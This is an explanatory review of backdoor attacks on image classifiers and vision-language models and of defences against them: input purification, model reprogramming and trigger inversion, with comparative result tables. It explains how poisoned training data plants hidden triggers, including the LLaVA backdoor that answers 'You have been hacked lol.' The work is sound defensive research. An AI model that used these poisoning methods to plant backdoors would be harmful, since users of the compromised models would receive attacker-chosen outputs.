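# Inversion-free backdoor defences that use input pre-processing and model reprogramming

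## Backdoored classifiers and defences that change only the input

A backdoor attack tampers with the training of a neural network so that the model misclassifies any input carrying a trigger as a class the attacker has chosen, called the target label. The trigger may be a small patch, a faint overlay or a slight distortion of the image. The model works normally on all other inputs. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that images were by far the most common subject.

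Some of these defences leave the suspect network unchanged and alter only its input. The simplest ones shrink, flip or blur each image, or use a second model to repaint it, to try to disrupt the trigger. Others try to reconstruct the trigger from the model (trigger inversion) and then remove it from incoming images. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) does not use trigger inversion. It trains a network to rewrite every image and gives the frozen model's output classes new meanings, a form of model reprogramming.

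### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Few users train large networks themselves, which gives attackers an opening. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers one user who sends a network design and training data to an outside company and gets trained weights back, and another who downloads a ready-made model and adapts it. Either user can measure accuracy on held-out images and reject a model that falls short, but this check misses the backdoor because the held-out images do not contain the trigger. In one demonstration, a backdoored street-sign classifier mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them, yet the backdoor reduced its accuracy on clean images by less than 1%.

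An attacker needs much less than full control of the training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set and can only add a few images. Around 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition set of about 600,000 were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time.

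The standard laboratory case uses CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes such as frog, ship and automobile. The attacker picks 10% of the training images, draws the same 3×3 square in the bottom right corner of each, and changes all their labels to one class, say automobile. The victim then trains a model on the whole set as usual. The square covers only 9 of an image's 1,024 pixels, but it is the only feature that consistently predicts the changed labels. The model therefore learns to associate the square with the target label, while learning the ordinary task from the other 45,000 images. Using this attack on ResNet-18, a common image network, Chen and colleagues got a model that classified 91.24% of clean test images correctly and assigned the target label to every test image with the square.

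### Seven attacks and their triggers

The attack just described is called BadNets. It is one of seven attacks that recur in tests of input-changing defences. Four of the seven, including BadNets, use a local patch.

PhysicalBA is a hardened version of BadNets. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found that moving an ordinary square patch trigger by two or three pixels at test time cut the attack's success rate from 100% to below 50%. Photographing a real object from a new distance can shift the trigger in a similar way. They therefore flipped, shrank and shifted the poisoned images at random during training, so that the patch would work wherever it appeared.

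The Label-Consistent attack addresses a different weakness, that a frog labelled "automobile" looks wrong to anyone who inspects the data. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) put the patch only on images that already belong to the target class. This hardly works on its own, because the network can learn to recognise automobiles without the patch. They therefore first distorted the poisoned images slightly, making them hard for a network to classify but not for a person, so that the patch was easier to learn than the rest of the image.

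Adaptive-Patch is an attack designed to evade defences that look for a separate cluster of poisoned images in the network's internal representations. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) added one of four half-transparent patches to each poisoned training image and kept the true labels on two thirds of these images. The network's output then depends on both the patch and the content of the picture, which makes the cluster less distinct. At test time, the attacker applies two of the patches together at full strength. The strongest cluster-based defence they tried removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in six older attacks but none in this one.

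The Blended attack spreads its trigger over the whole picture. If *x* is the image and *k* a pattern of the same size, the poisoned image is

x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x,

where α sets how strongly the pattern shows. Chen and colleagues, who devised the attack, used among other patterns a Hello Kitty cartoon. The REFINE experiments use the same cartoon with α = 0.1, which leaves a faint ghost over every pixel.

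WaNet and BATT use geometric triggers, so they add no pattern to the image. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) draws random displacements on a coarse 4×4 grid, smoothly interpolates them to the size of the image, and bends every poisoned picture by that one fixed warp. It also trains on pictures with slightly different warps and correct labels, because otherwise the network learned pixel artefacts instead of the warp. People asked to tell clean from poisoned pictures were wrong on 28% of them, compared with at most 7.7% for four earlier attacks. *DeBackdoor* (2025) classes this trigger as sample-specific. The pixel changes do differ between pictures, but the warp is the same in all of them.

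*BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a plain rotation or shift as the trigger. The researchers rotated the poisoned images by 16° and gave them the target label, then rotated the remaining images by random angles of up to 10° and kept their true labels. The network learned to react to the 16° rotation, although similar angles also triggered the backdoor fairly often. In tests with photographs of real traffic signs, the network classified all the pictures at the chosen angle as "Speed Limit 30" and classified those at other angles correctly.

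These differences matter a good deal for defences that edit the image to disarm a trigger. A patch sits in one place, so a defence can shift it, cover it or paint over it and leave most of the image unchanged. Blended leaves no clean region in the image. A warp or a rotation adds nothing foreign that a defence could remove, so the defence has to undo or overwhelm a change in the position of the content itself.

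### Measuring attack and defence

Three percentages describe how a model, with or without a defence in front of it, behaves.

- Benign accuracy (BA) is the share of clean test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Some papers call it clean accuracy.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label.
- Poisoned accuracy (PA) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true label.

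The definition of ASR needs one refinement. An automobile that the model calls an automobile is no success for the attacker, so Turner and colleagues count only images whose true class is not the target:

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = y_target | y ≠ y_target ],

where *f* is the model, *T* applies the trigger and *y* is the true label. Not every paper leaves the target class out. Xu and colleagues list an ASR of 9.98% on CIFAR-10 for a model with no backdoor in it, which is about what one would expect if the tenth of the test images that belong to the target class counted as hits. Under that convention an ASR near 10% can mean complete failure of the attack.

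With the stricter definition, each triggered image ends up in one of three places: the target label, its true label, or some other wrong class. It follows that PA can be at most 100% minus ASR, and that it can be far lower. Suppose the target is automobile. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 automobiles, which leaves 9,000 images to stamp with the trigger. Two imaginary defences might sort them like this:

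| | Target label | True label | Another wrong class | ASR | PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 90 | 8,100 | 810 | 1% | 90% |
| Defence B | 90 | 3,600 | 5,310 | 1% | 40% |

The two defences are equally good by ASR, but defence B only replaces the attacker's wrong answer with a random one. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a parking sign is not much better off than one that mistakes it for a speed limit. BA does not reveal this problem either, because it is measured only on clean images, and a defence can handle those well while still causing images with a trigger to be misclassified.

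Work on purifying images has begun to report PA as well as BA and ASR. *BDFirewall* (2025) aims to have triggered inputs classified by their true labels, and notes that good PA and good ASR are hard to achieve together for some kinds of trigger. *SemPurify* (2026) reports all three figures. The main results for REFINE include only BA and ASR.

### Three families of defence

A defender whose model may be backdoored can change the inputs, repair the model, or reject suspicious inputs. Chen and colleagues use this division in the REFINE paper and call the first kind pre-processing defences.

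Repair means altering the weights. The defender may train the model further on clean data (fine-tuning), delete neurons that clean images hardly activate (pruning), or combine the two. When repair works, it removes the backdoor from the model itself. In tests by Li and colleagues, such a combination reduced the ASR of BadNets from 100% to under 1% on two networks and lowered clean accuracy by at most two points. But results vary with the attack. On traffic signs, Xu and colleagues found that neural attention distillation reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.21% but left that of their own rotation trigger at 99.99%. Plain fine-tuning can fail even against BadNets, the oldest attack, and left its ASR at 91.67% in one of the REFINE experiments.

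Defences that reject inputs leave the weights unchanged and try to detect triggered images as they arrive. STRIP, an early example, perturbs an image in several ways and checks whether the prediction stays the same, since a trigger tends to override the rest of the image. Any such filter will sometimes reject clean images. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists these false alarms and added delay among the drawbacks of defending at inference time. A more important limitation is that rejected images get no prediction.

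Pre-processing is useful when repairing the model is not an option and refusing suspicious inputs would be of little help. Suppose a company has bought a sign classifier from a supplier and cannot or will not retrain it. A car approaching a junction must still identify the sign, whether or not it carries a trigger. The company can instead alter the image so that the trigger stops working and the sign stays recognisable. Li and colleagues add that simple transformations such as flipping take almost no computation, need no data, and do not depend on knowing which attack the supplier used. They regard these transformations as the first choice for anyone who reaches a model only through an online service.

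These defences leave the backdoor in the weights, so they protect the model only while every image passes through the pre-processing step. The backdoor remains fully effective in any program that calls the model directly. Someone who later adapts the same weights to a new task may also inherit it. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier of US signs to read Swedish ones, its accuracy still fell by 25% on average when the trigger was present. Pre-processing also changes every input, because the defender does not know which images carry a trigger. Any damage to clean images lowers BA, even if the model never had a backdoor.

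### What the defender has to work with

Which defences a user can apply depends partly on their access to the model. Abad and colleagues call the setting white-box when the defender has the architecture, weights, training procedure and training data, and black-box when the defender can only submit inputs and see outputs. Everything between is grey-box. A defender can flip an image without access to the weights, but training a module that sits in front of a frozen network normally requires using the weights without changing them, to calculate how a small change in the image would change the network's output.

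The other assumption is that the defender has a trusted set of clean images. Most papers assume this at least for measuring accuracy, and many methods also train on the images. Abad and colleagues consider access to the clean training set itself unrealistic for models that circulate on public repositories, and suggest assuming access to images of the same kind that were not part of it. Even this is a demanding assumption, because someone who got both the model and its data from the same stranger has no obvious way of knowing that the data are clean.

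Pre-processing defences differ widely in how much model access and clean data they need. The main version of REFINE needs the model's weights and a set of clean images from the same distribution as the training data, though the images need no labels. *SemPurify* needs neither the model's internals nor clean images from the task, and relies on an existing pretrained restoration network.

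## Transforming or restoring the image: ShrinkPad, BDMAE, ZIP and SemPurify

A defender with no clean images and no access to the model's internals can still edit each image before submitting it. ShrinkPad applies a simple geometric transformation. BDMAE, ZIP and SemPurify use a second network, pretrained on other images, to repaint part or all of the image. None of the four methods requires training the suspect model.

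### How each method changes the image

ShrinkPad, which Li and colleagues proposed in their work on physical attacks, makes the image slightly smaller and fills the freed space with a black border. If it shrinks a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image to 28×28 and centres it in a 32×32 frame, the border is two pixels wide, and a 3×3 patch in the bottom right corner moves two pixels up and two to the left. The patch also shrinks to about 2.6 pixels across, which blends its edges with the surrounding pixels. Li and colleagues found that even this small a shift often stops an ordinary patch from triggering the backdoor. The object in the picture also moves and shrinks, but a good classifier should still recognise it.

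*Mask and Restore* (2023) introduces BDMAE, which tries to find the trigger and then repaint only that region. BDMAE divides the image into small squares, hides most of them at random, and fills the gaps with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to predict hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. It repeats this with other random choices. It then measures the structural similarity between the restorations and the original, meaning how closely their regions match, and checks whether the suspect model still predicts the same label. A patch trigger tends to produce low similarity, because the autoencoder cannot reconstruct it from its surroundings, and removing it tends to change the label. BDMAE turns these results into a map of suspicion scores, refines the map using assumptions about the shape of triggers, and blends restored content into the high-scoring regions. The label check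 requires repeated queries to the suspect model for every image.

ZIP damages the whole image, for example by blurring it or turning it grey, instead of trying to find the trigger. It then repairs the damage with a diffusion model, a network that produces a picture by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. The damaged image guides this process so that the result shows the same scene, and the diffusion model supplies the missing detail. Because the model was trained on ordinary pictures, it is unlikely to reproduce the trigger, but the detail it adds may also differ from the original.

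SemPurify, from October 2026, also blurs first and restores afterwards, but it gives the restoring network more information about the picture. It works in three steps:

1. An image-tagging network, the Recognize Anything Model, processes the unblurred picture. It produces a list of tags, such as "church", "tower" and "sky", and a set of embeddings, which are numerical descriptions of finer visual features.
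2. A blur or a similar transformation damages any trigger.
3. Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, rebuilds the picture. The blurred image supplies the layout, and the tags and embeddings supply the content.

The training objective for the restoring network is the usual one for diffusion models, with the extra information as inputs:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, x⁺, S_e, S_t)‖².

Here ε is the noise added to a compressed version of the image, z_t is the noisy result at step *t*, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of ε, which depends on the blurred image x⁺, the embeddings S_e and the tags S_t. The defender does not have to do this training. *SemPurify* used an existing restoration model without further adjustment in its experiments.

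The tagger's input includes the trigger, which could in principle spoil the guidance. In one example from the paper, a patch made the classifier label a church as a dog. The patch added two tags, "daylight" and "lead to", to the dozen that the clean picture had received, neither of them related to dogs. One would hope for this result, since the attacker poisoned the classifier and had no influence on the tagger.

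Two related methods treat different kinds of trigger differently. SampDetox adds light noise to the whole image to break faint triggers, adds stronger noise where structural similarity suggests a visible one, and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. BDFirewall has three stages. First, one network locates a patch and another fills the hole. Next, a third network estimates any faint overlay and subtracts it. Finally, a little noise followed by a short diffusion run deals with subtle changes such as warps. Unlike SemPurify, BDFirewall needs a small clean dataset that resembles the task. Against a 3×3 patch on CIFAR-10, it reached a BA of 87.13%, an ASR of 2.38% and a PA of 84.73%, compared with 86.58%, 14.12% and 71.90% for SampDetox. Adding noise before removing the patch raised BDFirewall's ASR to between 25% and 33%, because the diffusion model smooths away the sharp edges that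 the first network uses to detect a patch.

### The trade-off between removing triggers and keeping accuracy

A defender who does not know the trigger cannot remove only the trigger, so the defence has to disturb features across the image, including those the classifier needs for its ordinary task. A mild change may leave the trigger working, but a strong one may make the object in the image hard to recognise.

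In the REFINE paper, Chen and colleagues varied the strength of two defences against BadNets on CIFAR-10. They increased the pad size for ShrinkPad and the mask ratio (the share of the image that the autoencoder has to fill in) for BDMAE. Both ASR and BA fell as these settings rose. The researchers also plotted the model's internal representations of clean and triggered images from the same class. Stronger transformations moved the representations of triggered images further from their original positions, as intended, but also moved the centre of the clean ones.

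They attribute this to the output classes staying the same before and after the defence. The same network must still classify a transformed frog as a frog, so the transformation can't change the image very much. REFINE later relaxes this constraint by changing what the output classes mean. The experiment covers only one attack, but *SemPurify* reports the same pattern on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where it compares restoration guided by tags alone with restoration guided by embeddings alone. Against BadNets, tags alone gave an ASR of 0.16% and a BA of 68.84%, while embeddings alone gave 1.07% and 83.21%. Tags carry less of the original image, so the restored image keeps less of the trigger but also less of everything else.

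BDMAE partly avoids the trade-off because it can leave most of the image unchanged once it has found the trigger. *Mask and Restore* makes this argument against blurring and ShrinkPad, which both change the whole image. But this only helps when the trigger occupies a separate region. When BDMAE misses the trigger, its output is nearly identical to the poisoned image. In the SemPurify experiments, the average structural similarity between WaNet-warped images before and after BDMAE was 0.99, where 1 means identical. This was a higher score than any other defence compared, but BDMAE had left the trigger in place.

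### Results against seven attacks

Chen and colleagues tested ShrinkPad, BDMAE and ZIP against all seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. Each cell below gives BA and then ASR, in per cent.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | ShrinkPad | ZIP | BDMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 91.24 / 100 | 84.51 / 13.37 | 81.95 / 19.06 | 89.53 / 3.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 91.04 / 100 | 83.95 / 5.94 | 81.54 / 3.72 | 89.08 / 84.80 |
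| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 91.15 / 99.97 | 84.45 / 34.79 | 81.79 / 7.58 | 87.45 / 99.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | PhysicalBA | 93.77 / 99.99 | 90.07 / 13.67 | 78.32 / 25.24 | 93.07 / 3.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | BATT | 92.48 / 100 | 86.13 / 100 | 82.27 / 98.89 | 91.71 / 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label-Consistent | 92.12 / 95.95 | 85.87 / 9.61 | 81.93 / 90.08 | 90.18 / 4.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Patch | 91.34 / 97.17 | 84.42 / 9.34 | 81.65 / 78.49 | 89.14 / 10.30 |
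| ImageNet | BadNets | 65.42 / 99.55 | 61.44 / 2.65 | 59.12 / 11.43 | 53.64 / 3.51 |
| ImageNet | Blended | 66.15 / 98.93 | 59.84 / 24.53 | 59.32 / 92.98 | 54.80 / 96.08 |
| ImageNet | WaNet | 67.11 / 98.81 | 59.44 / 40.12 | 57.92 / 0.82 | 52.12 / 94.82 |
| ImageNet | PhysicalBA | 71.64 / 99.80 | 71.80 / 56.73 | 64.00 / 17.63 | 58.40 / 8.98 |
| ImageNet | BATT | 67.76 / 100 | 70.40 / 100 | 65.92 / 98.57 | 58.88 / 100 |
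| ImageNet | Label-Consistent | 67.44 / 80.96 | 61.48 / 0.86 | 60.24 / 77.02 | 54.84 / 10.65 |
| ImageNet | Adaptive-Patch | 66.76 / 93.20 | 62.44 / 6.37 | 61.28 / 94.57 | 56.16 / 69.40 |

BDMAE works best against patches on CIFAR-10, where it lowers BA by at most about two points and leaves an ASR of around 10% or less. It achieves very little against Blended and WaNet, which have no separate region to find. On the larger ImageNet pictures, it lowers BA by 9 to 15 points.

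ZIP nearly eliminates WaNet on both datasets, presumably because blurring hides WaNet's small displacements and the diffusion model then redraws the edges in more natural positions. It also works against Blended on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, possibly because a cartoon spread over a 224×224 picture has large shapes that could survive a blur.

The Label-Consistent result is harder to explain. That attack used the same patch as BadNets in these experiments, yet its ASR on CIFAR-10 after ZIP was 90.08%, compared with 19.06% for BadNets. A defence's success therefore depends on how the attacker trained the model as well as on what the trigger looks like, possibly because a partly erased patch can still activate some backdoors but not others.

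No method made any real difference to BATT. Its trigger is a rotation of the whole image, and a rotated stop sign is still rotated after shrinking or blurring. The restoring networks don't straighten it either, because tilted objects are common in ordinary photographs.

### What happens to the triggered images

These figures don't show whether a triggered image gets its true label once the attack has failed. *SemPurify* reports PA for five attacks. Its "Semantic Blended" attack uses the Hello Kitty cartoon at 10% strength, as in the REFINE experiments, while its "Blended" attack uses random noise at 20%. The CIFAR-10 results below give BA, ASR and PA in per cent.

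| Attack | ShrinkPad | ZIP | BDMAE | SampDetox | SemPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 57.99 / 2.85 / 57.85 | 82.55 / 0.90 / 82.13 | 87.00 / 0.66 / 86.17 | 77.54 / 1.04 / 76.11 | 86.66 / 0.90 / 86.18 |
| PhysicalBA | 91.45 / 91.14 / 17.50 | 87.00 / 0.80 / 86.71 | 94.38 / 16.14 / 77.92 | 81.48 / 1.06 / 79.92 | 90.80 / 0.11 / 90.76 |
| Blended | 59.14 / 0.56 / 36.85 | 72.65 / 1.60 / 58.14 | 86.69 / 30.51 / 30.11 | 77.19 / 0.72 / 69.17 | 86.47 / 1.17 / 82.84 |
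| Semantic Blended | 59.51 / 1.57 / 51.72 | 77.33 / 1.23 / 75.82 | 86.96 / 97.00 / 2.80 | 77.55 / 1.19 / 72.79 | 84.41 / 2.37 / 83.16 |
| WaNet | 58.41 / 13.22 / 53.52 | 58.77 / 9.12 / 55.79 | 86.33 / 57.27 / 32.58 | 76.89 / 0.51 / 74.27 | 83.11 / 1.41 / 82.08 |

Some pairs of ASR and PA add up to more than 100%. The undefended models also have a PA of about 10%, which suggests that PA here includes triggered images whose true class is the target class.

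The Blended attack shows most clearly why PA matters. ShrinkPad reduced its ASR to 0.56%, the lowest in that row, but the model correctly classified only 36.85% of the triggered images. Shrinking disabled the trigger but left its noise in the image, which was now also smaller. With SemPurify, PA was 82.84%, close to its BA of 86.47%. For patch triggers, PA and BA are almost equal under ZIP, SampDetox and SemPurify, because little is wrong with the image once the patch is gone.

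SemPurify had the highest average PA on all three datasets in its paper: 85.00% on CIFAR-10, 85.76% on the German traffic-sign set GTSRB and 82.57% on Imagenette. ZIP came second on GTSRB and Imagenette, but SampDetox was ahead of it on CIFAR-10. SemPurify does not fully avoid the trade-off. On GTSRB with the WaNet backdoor, it lowered BA from 98.13% to 81.64%, while BDMAE left it at 97.27%. The SemPurify experiments also omit BATT, Label-Consistent and Adaptive-Patch, the attacks on which ZIP did worst in the REFINE experiments. BATT would be the most informative of these to test, because SemPurify takes the layout of its output from the blurred input, so an image rotated by BATT would probably stay rotated.

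### Why the same defence gets different scores

The two papers report very different results for ShrinkPad. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues list a BA of 84.51% and an ASR of 13.37%, while the SemPurify experiments give 57.99% and 2.85%. Given the trade-off, a larger pad size in the SemPurify experiments could explain why both figures are lower, but this is a guess because neither paper gives the pad size in its description of the main experiments.

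Other settings differ too. Chen and colleagues used a ResNet-18 network, a 3×3 patch and a 10% poisoning rate, while the SemPurify experiments used the deeper ResNet-34, a 2×2 patch and a 5% rate. A smaller patch loses more of its shape when the image shrinks, and fewer poisoned examples may produce a weaker backdoor. Both differences could lower ASR, but neither explains why clean accuracy fell by 30 points in one paper and by 7 in the other.

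The PhysicalBA results point to a better explanation, which is that the gap has more to do with how each team trained its classifier than with ShrinkPad itself. ShrinkPad lowered that model's BA by only 3 points in the SemPurify experiments and 4 in those of Chen and colleagues. PhysicalBA includes shrunken and shifted images in training, so its model can classify them well. In the SemPurify experiments that model was also more accurate than the others before any defence, at 94.59% compared with about 88%, which is the kind of gain that varied training images usually bring. The other models in that paper were probably trained on few such images and so lost accuracy when ShrinkPad produced them. If the BadNets model of Chen and colleagues was trained on more of them, it was also trained with its patch in more positions, which would explain the higher ASR.

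Results from two more papers make it less likely that any single setting is responsible. *Lite-BD* (2026), which proposes another defence based on image transformations, also tests ShrinkPad, ZIP and SampDetox. The table shows BA and ASR for BadNets on CIFAR-10 in all four papers.

| Source | ShrinkPad | ZIP | SampDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 84.51 / 13.37 | 81.95 / 19.06 | not tested |
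| *SemPurify* | 57.99 / 2.85 | 82.55 / 0.90 | 77.54 / 1.04 |
| *Lite-BD* | 69.9 / 49.5 | 88.6 / 100.0 | 76.3 / 98.8 |
| *BDFirewall* | not tested | 74.71 / 81.10 | 86.58 / 14.12 |

Pad size alone cannot explain the differences in ShrinkPad's results, because *Lite-BD* reports a lower BA than Chen and colleagues but a much higher ASR, whereas a change in pad size would move both in the same direction. For ZIP, the ASR ranges from under 1% to 100%. Patch size and poisoning rate cannot account for all of this variation, because the BDFirewall experiments and those of Chen and colleagues both used a 3×3 patch and a 10% rate but got 81.10% and 19.06% respectively. The strength of the blur and the exact pattern of the patch are plausible causes. A defence's result in one paper is therefore a poor guide to how it would do in another, though comparisons within one table are fairly informative.

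The results for PhysicalBA disagree in the opposite direction. Its training included shrinking and shifting, so ShrinkPad should have little effect on it. In the SemPurify experiments, the ASR after ShrinkPad was 91.14%, and on Imagenette ShrinkPad raised the ASR from 69.09% to 85.26%. Chen and colleagues, however, recorded 13.67% on CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the attack.

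### Vision-language models

All the results so far concern classifiers. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (March 2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried the same kinds of defence on models that answer questions about images or write captions for them. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open model, on 3,000 examples, half of which carried a trigger. The model then produced "You have been hacked lol." on triggered images. The table shows the ASR, in per cent, remaining after each defence on VQAv2, a question-answering dataset, and COCO, a captioning dataset.

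| Dataset | Attack | BDMAE | ZIP | SampDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | BadNets | 88.28 | 80.47 | 94.53 |
| VQAv2 | Blended | 100.00 | 84.77 | 98.83 |
| VQAv2 | WaNet | 99.22 | 7.03 | 95.31 |
| COCO | BadNets | 26.95 | 34.25 | 40.62 |
| COCO | Blended | 96.09 | 65.23 | 90.23 |
| COCO | WaNet | 98.83 | 5.86 | 87.50 |

Three other attacks, two of them designed for vision-language models, kept an ASR of at least 74% on VQAv2 under all of these defences. The one clear success was ZIP against WaNet, where ZIP worked on all four datasets in the study.

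Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to attention, which determines how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. In a backdoored model, the image regions containing the trigger draw attention away from the user's question. When the researchers spread attention evenly over the image, the backdoor stopped working even though every pixel of the trigger remained. Their defence detects inputs with this attention pattern and makes the model ignore the image regions responsible. It reduced ASR to about 5% or less, but it needs access to the model's internals and, in their experiments, 200 clean examples.

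The set-up may also explain some of the failure. A backdoor trained on 1,500 poisoned examples out of 3,000 is probably robust. The BadNets patch was 30 pixels wide and the blur in ZIP had a width of only 8, which would leave much of the patch visible. Zhang and colleagues also had to drop BDMAE's label test, since these models produce sentences instead of class labels. *SemPurify* reports quite different results for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. ZIP and SampDetox brought the ASR of the BadCLIP attack below 6% on two datasets, and SemPurify brought it to 3.20% or less, but BDMAE left it at 36% and 49%.

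Editing the image can set off the backdoor by accident. Zhang and colleagues also tested a combination of mirroring, shrinking with padding, and rotation. On one captioning dataset, it reduced the ASR of an invisible, image-specific trigger to 8.20%, but the quality score for captions of clean images fell from about 132 to 72. They investigated such drops and found that the model often gave the attacker's sentence in response to clean images.

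## Reconstructing the trigger: Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BTI-DBF

Trigger inversion tries to recover the trigger from the model itself, whereas ShrinkPad, BDMAE, ZIP and SemPurify have to work without knowing the trigger. A defender who knew it could remove it and leave the rest of the image almost unchanged, which would largely avoid the trade-off between ASR and BA. The three methods in this section need the model's weights and a small set of clean, labelled images.

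### Searching for the smallest trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), the first of these methods, searches for the smallest change that makes a model assign all images to a given class, and repeats the search for every class. Making a model classify every frog, ship and horse as an "automobile" normally takes a large change to the images, but a few pixels are enough if the model has a backdoor targeting that class. The attacker's target label should therefore need a much smaller change than the others.

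They describe a trigger by a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask *m*, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Adding the trigger to an image *x* gives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.

Where the mask is 1 the pattern replaces the pixel, and where it is 0 the pixel stays as it was. For a candidate target label y_t, the search solves

min over m, Δ of ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|,

where *f* is the suspect model, ℓ is the classification loss and |m| is the sum of the mask's values. The first term rewards triggers that produce the label y_t on the clean images, and the second penalises large triggers. The weight λ changes during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images.

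The result is one trigger per class, and an outlier test then compares their sizes. The test measures how far each size is from the median size, and its unit of spread is the median of those distances multiplied by 1.4826. A class is suspect if its trigger is more than two units below the median size. Suppose ten classes have triggers of size 10, 70, 74, 78, 80, 84, 86, 90, 95 and 100. The median is 82 and the median distance from it is 8, so one unit is about 11.9. The smallest trigger is 6.1 units below the median, so its class is suspect, while no other trigger is more than 1.6 units from the median.

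In tests on six backdoored models, the target label always scored above 3, while the clean versions of the same models stayed below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 classes that were not backdoor targets in a face-recognition model with 1,283 people. Searching all of that model's classes took 5.2 hours, which early stopping reduced to 1.3 hours.

Gradient-based searches like this one may work because an approximate trigger can still activate the backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes a finding that a backdoored model's output often changes little around inputs that carry the trigger. A search could therefore succeed without finding the attacker's exact pattern.

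### Triggers that are not small patches

The penalty on mask size relies on the trigger being small. On 32×32-pixel traffic signs, Neural Cleanse stopped detecting white-square triggers once they were larger than about 14×14. The Blended attack is a problem for the same reason. Its formula is a special case of the one above, with a mask of 0.1 at every pixel, so the search could in principle find it. But that mask has a total size of about 102 on a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9 for the 3×3 BadNets patch, so the penalty pushes the search towards something smaller.

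WaNet does not fit the formula at all, because no fixed mask and pattern can bend the contents of an image. To cover such attacks, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, first convert the image into another representation, apply the mask and pattern there, and convert it back:

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t).

Here *t* is the pattern and φ is the conversion. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's. For a photo filter or a warp, φ should convert the image into a representation in which the attacker's change looks like a simple replacement. The defender doesn't know this representation, so UNICORN trains two U-Nets (networks that turn one image into another) to approximate φ and its inverse while it searches for the mask and pattern.

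Two networks with that much freedom could find all sorts of changes that fool the model. UNICORN therefore imposes four constraints:

- Converting an image and converting it back must nearly reproduce the original.
- The mask may cover at most about 10% of the new representation.
- The triggered image must look similar to the clean one, with a structural similarity above 0.85.
- A small part of the model's internal activations must be enough to produce the target label, whatever the rest of the image contains.

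For its last constraint, UNICORN combines the suspected backdoor activations from a triggered image with the remaining activations from a different clean image, and checks whether the model still predicts the target label. In a test with one network on CIFAR-10, the reconstructed triggers made the model predict the target label on 94.25% of unseen images with this constraint and 64.56% without it.

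With ten clean images per class, UNICORN's reconstructed trigger for WaNet worked on 99.95% of unseen CIFAR-10 images, while the one from Neural Cleanse worked on 61.90%. For an ordinary patch trigger, the figures were 99.61% and 92.40%. A high success rate means that the reconstructed trigger fools the model, but it may not be the trigger the attacker used.

### Setting aside the features of ordinary classification

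Neural Cleanse and UNICORN both have to assume a form for the trigger and try every class as the possible target. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a different approach, BTI-DBF. The defender has clean images but no triggered ones, so BTI-DBF first identifies the features that the model needs for clean images and then looks for a trigger in the remaining features.

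It splits the model into the convolutional layers S_a, which compute a set of features from an image, and the final layers S_b, which turn the features into a prediction. A mask *m* gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1. BTI-DBF chooses the mask by solving

min over m of Σ [ L(S_b(S_a(x)·m), y) − L(S_b(S_a(x)·(1 − m)), y) ],

where *y* is the true label, L is the classification loss and the sum runs over the clean images. The first term is small when the selected features are enough for a correct prediction. The second has a minus sign, so the search also tries to make the remaining features give wrong predictions.

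The second step trains a generator G, again a U-Net, that turns a clean image into a triggered one:

min over G of Σ ( ‖(S_a(x) − S_a(G(x)))·m‖ − ‖(S_a(x) − S_a(G(x)))·(1 − m)‖ ), with ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ τ.

For a picture of a frog, the generator must keep the features that identify a frog, change the other features as much as possible, and alter the picture itself by no more than τ. In a backdoored model, adding something like the trigger should be an efficient way to do this. Neither formula contains a target label, so BTI-DBF needs only one search however many classes there are. It was the fastest of the six inversion methods compared.

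They also checked whether the reconstructed triggers led to the right class. For each attack, they trained ten CIFAR-10 models with different target labels and ran each method five times per model. The table shows the percentage of these 50 runs in which most triggered images received the attacker's label. The IAD attack generates a different trigger for each image, and BppAttack slightly reduces the number of colours.

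| Attack | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Blended (noise) | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Label-Consistent | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| WaNet | 16 | 86 | 100 |
| IAD | 18 | 18 | 100 |
| BppAttack | 16 | 34 | 98 |

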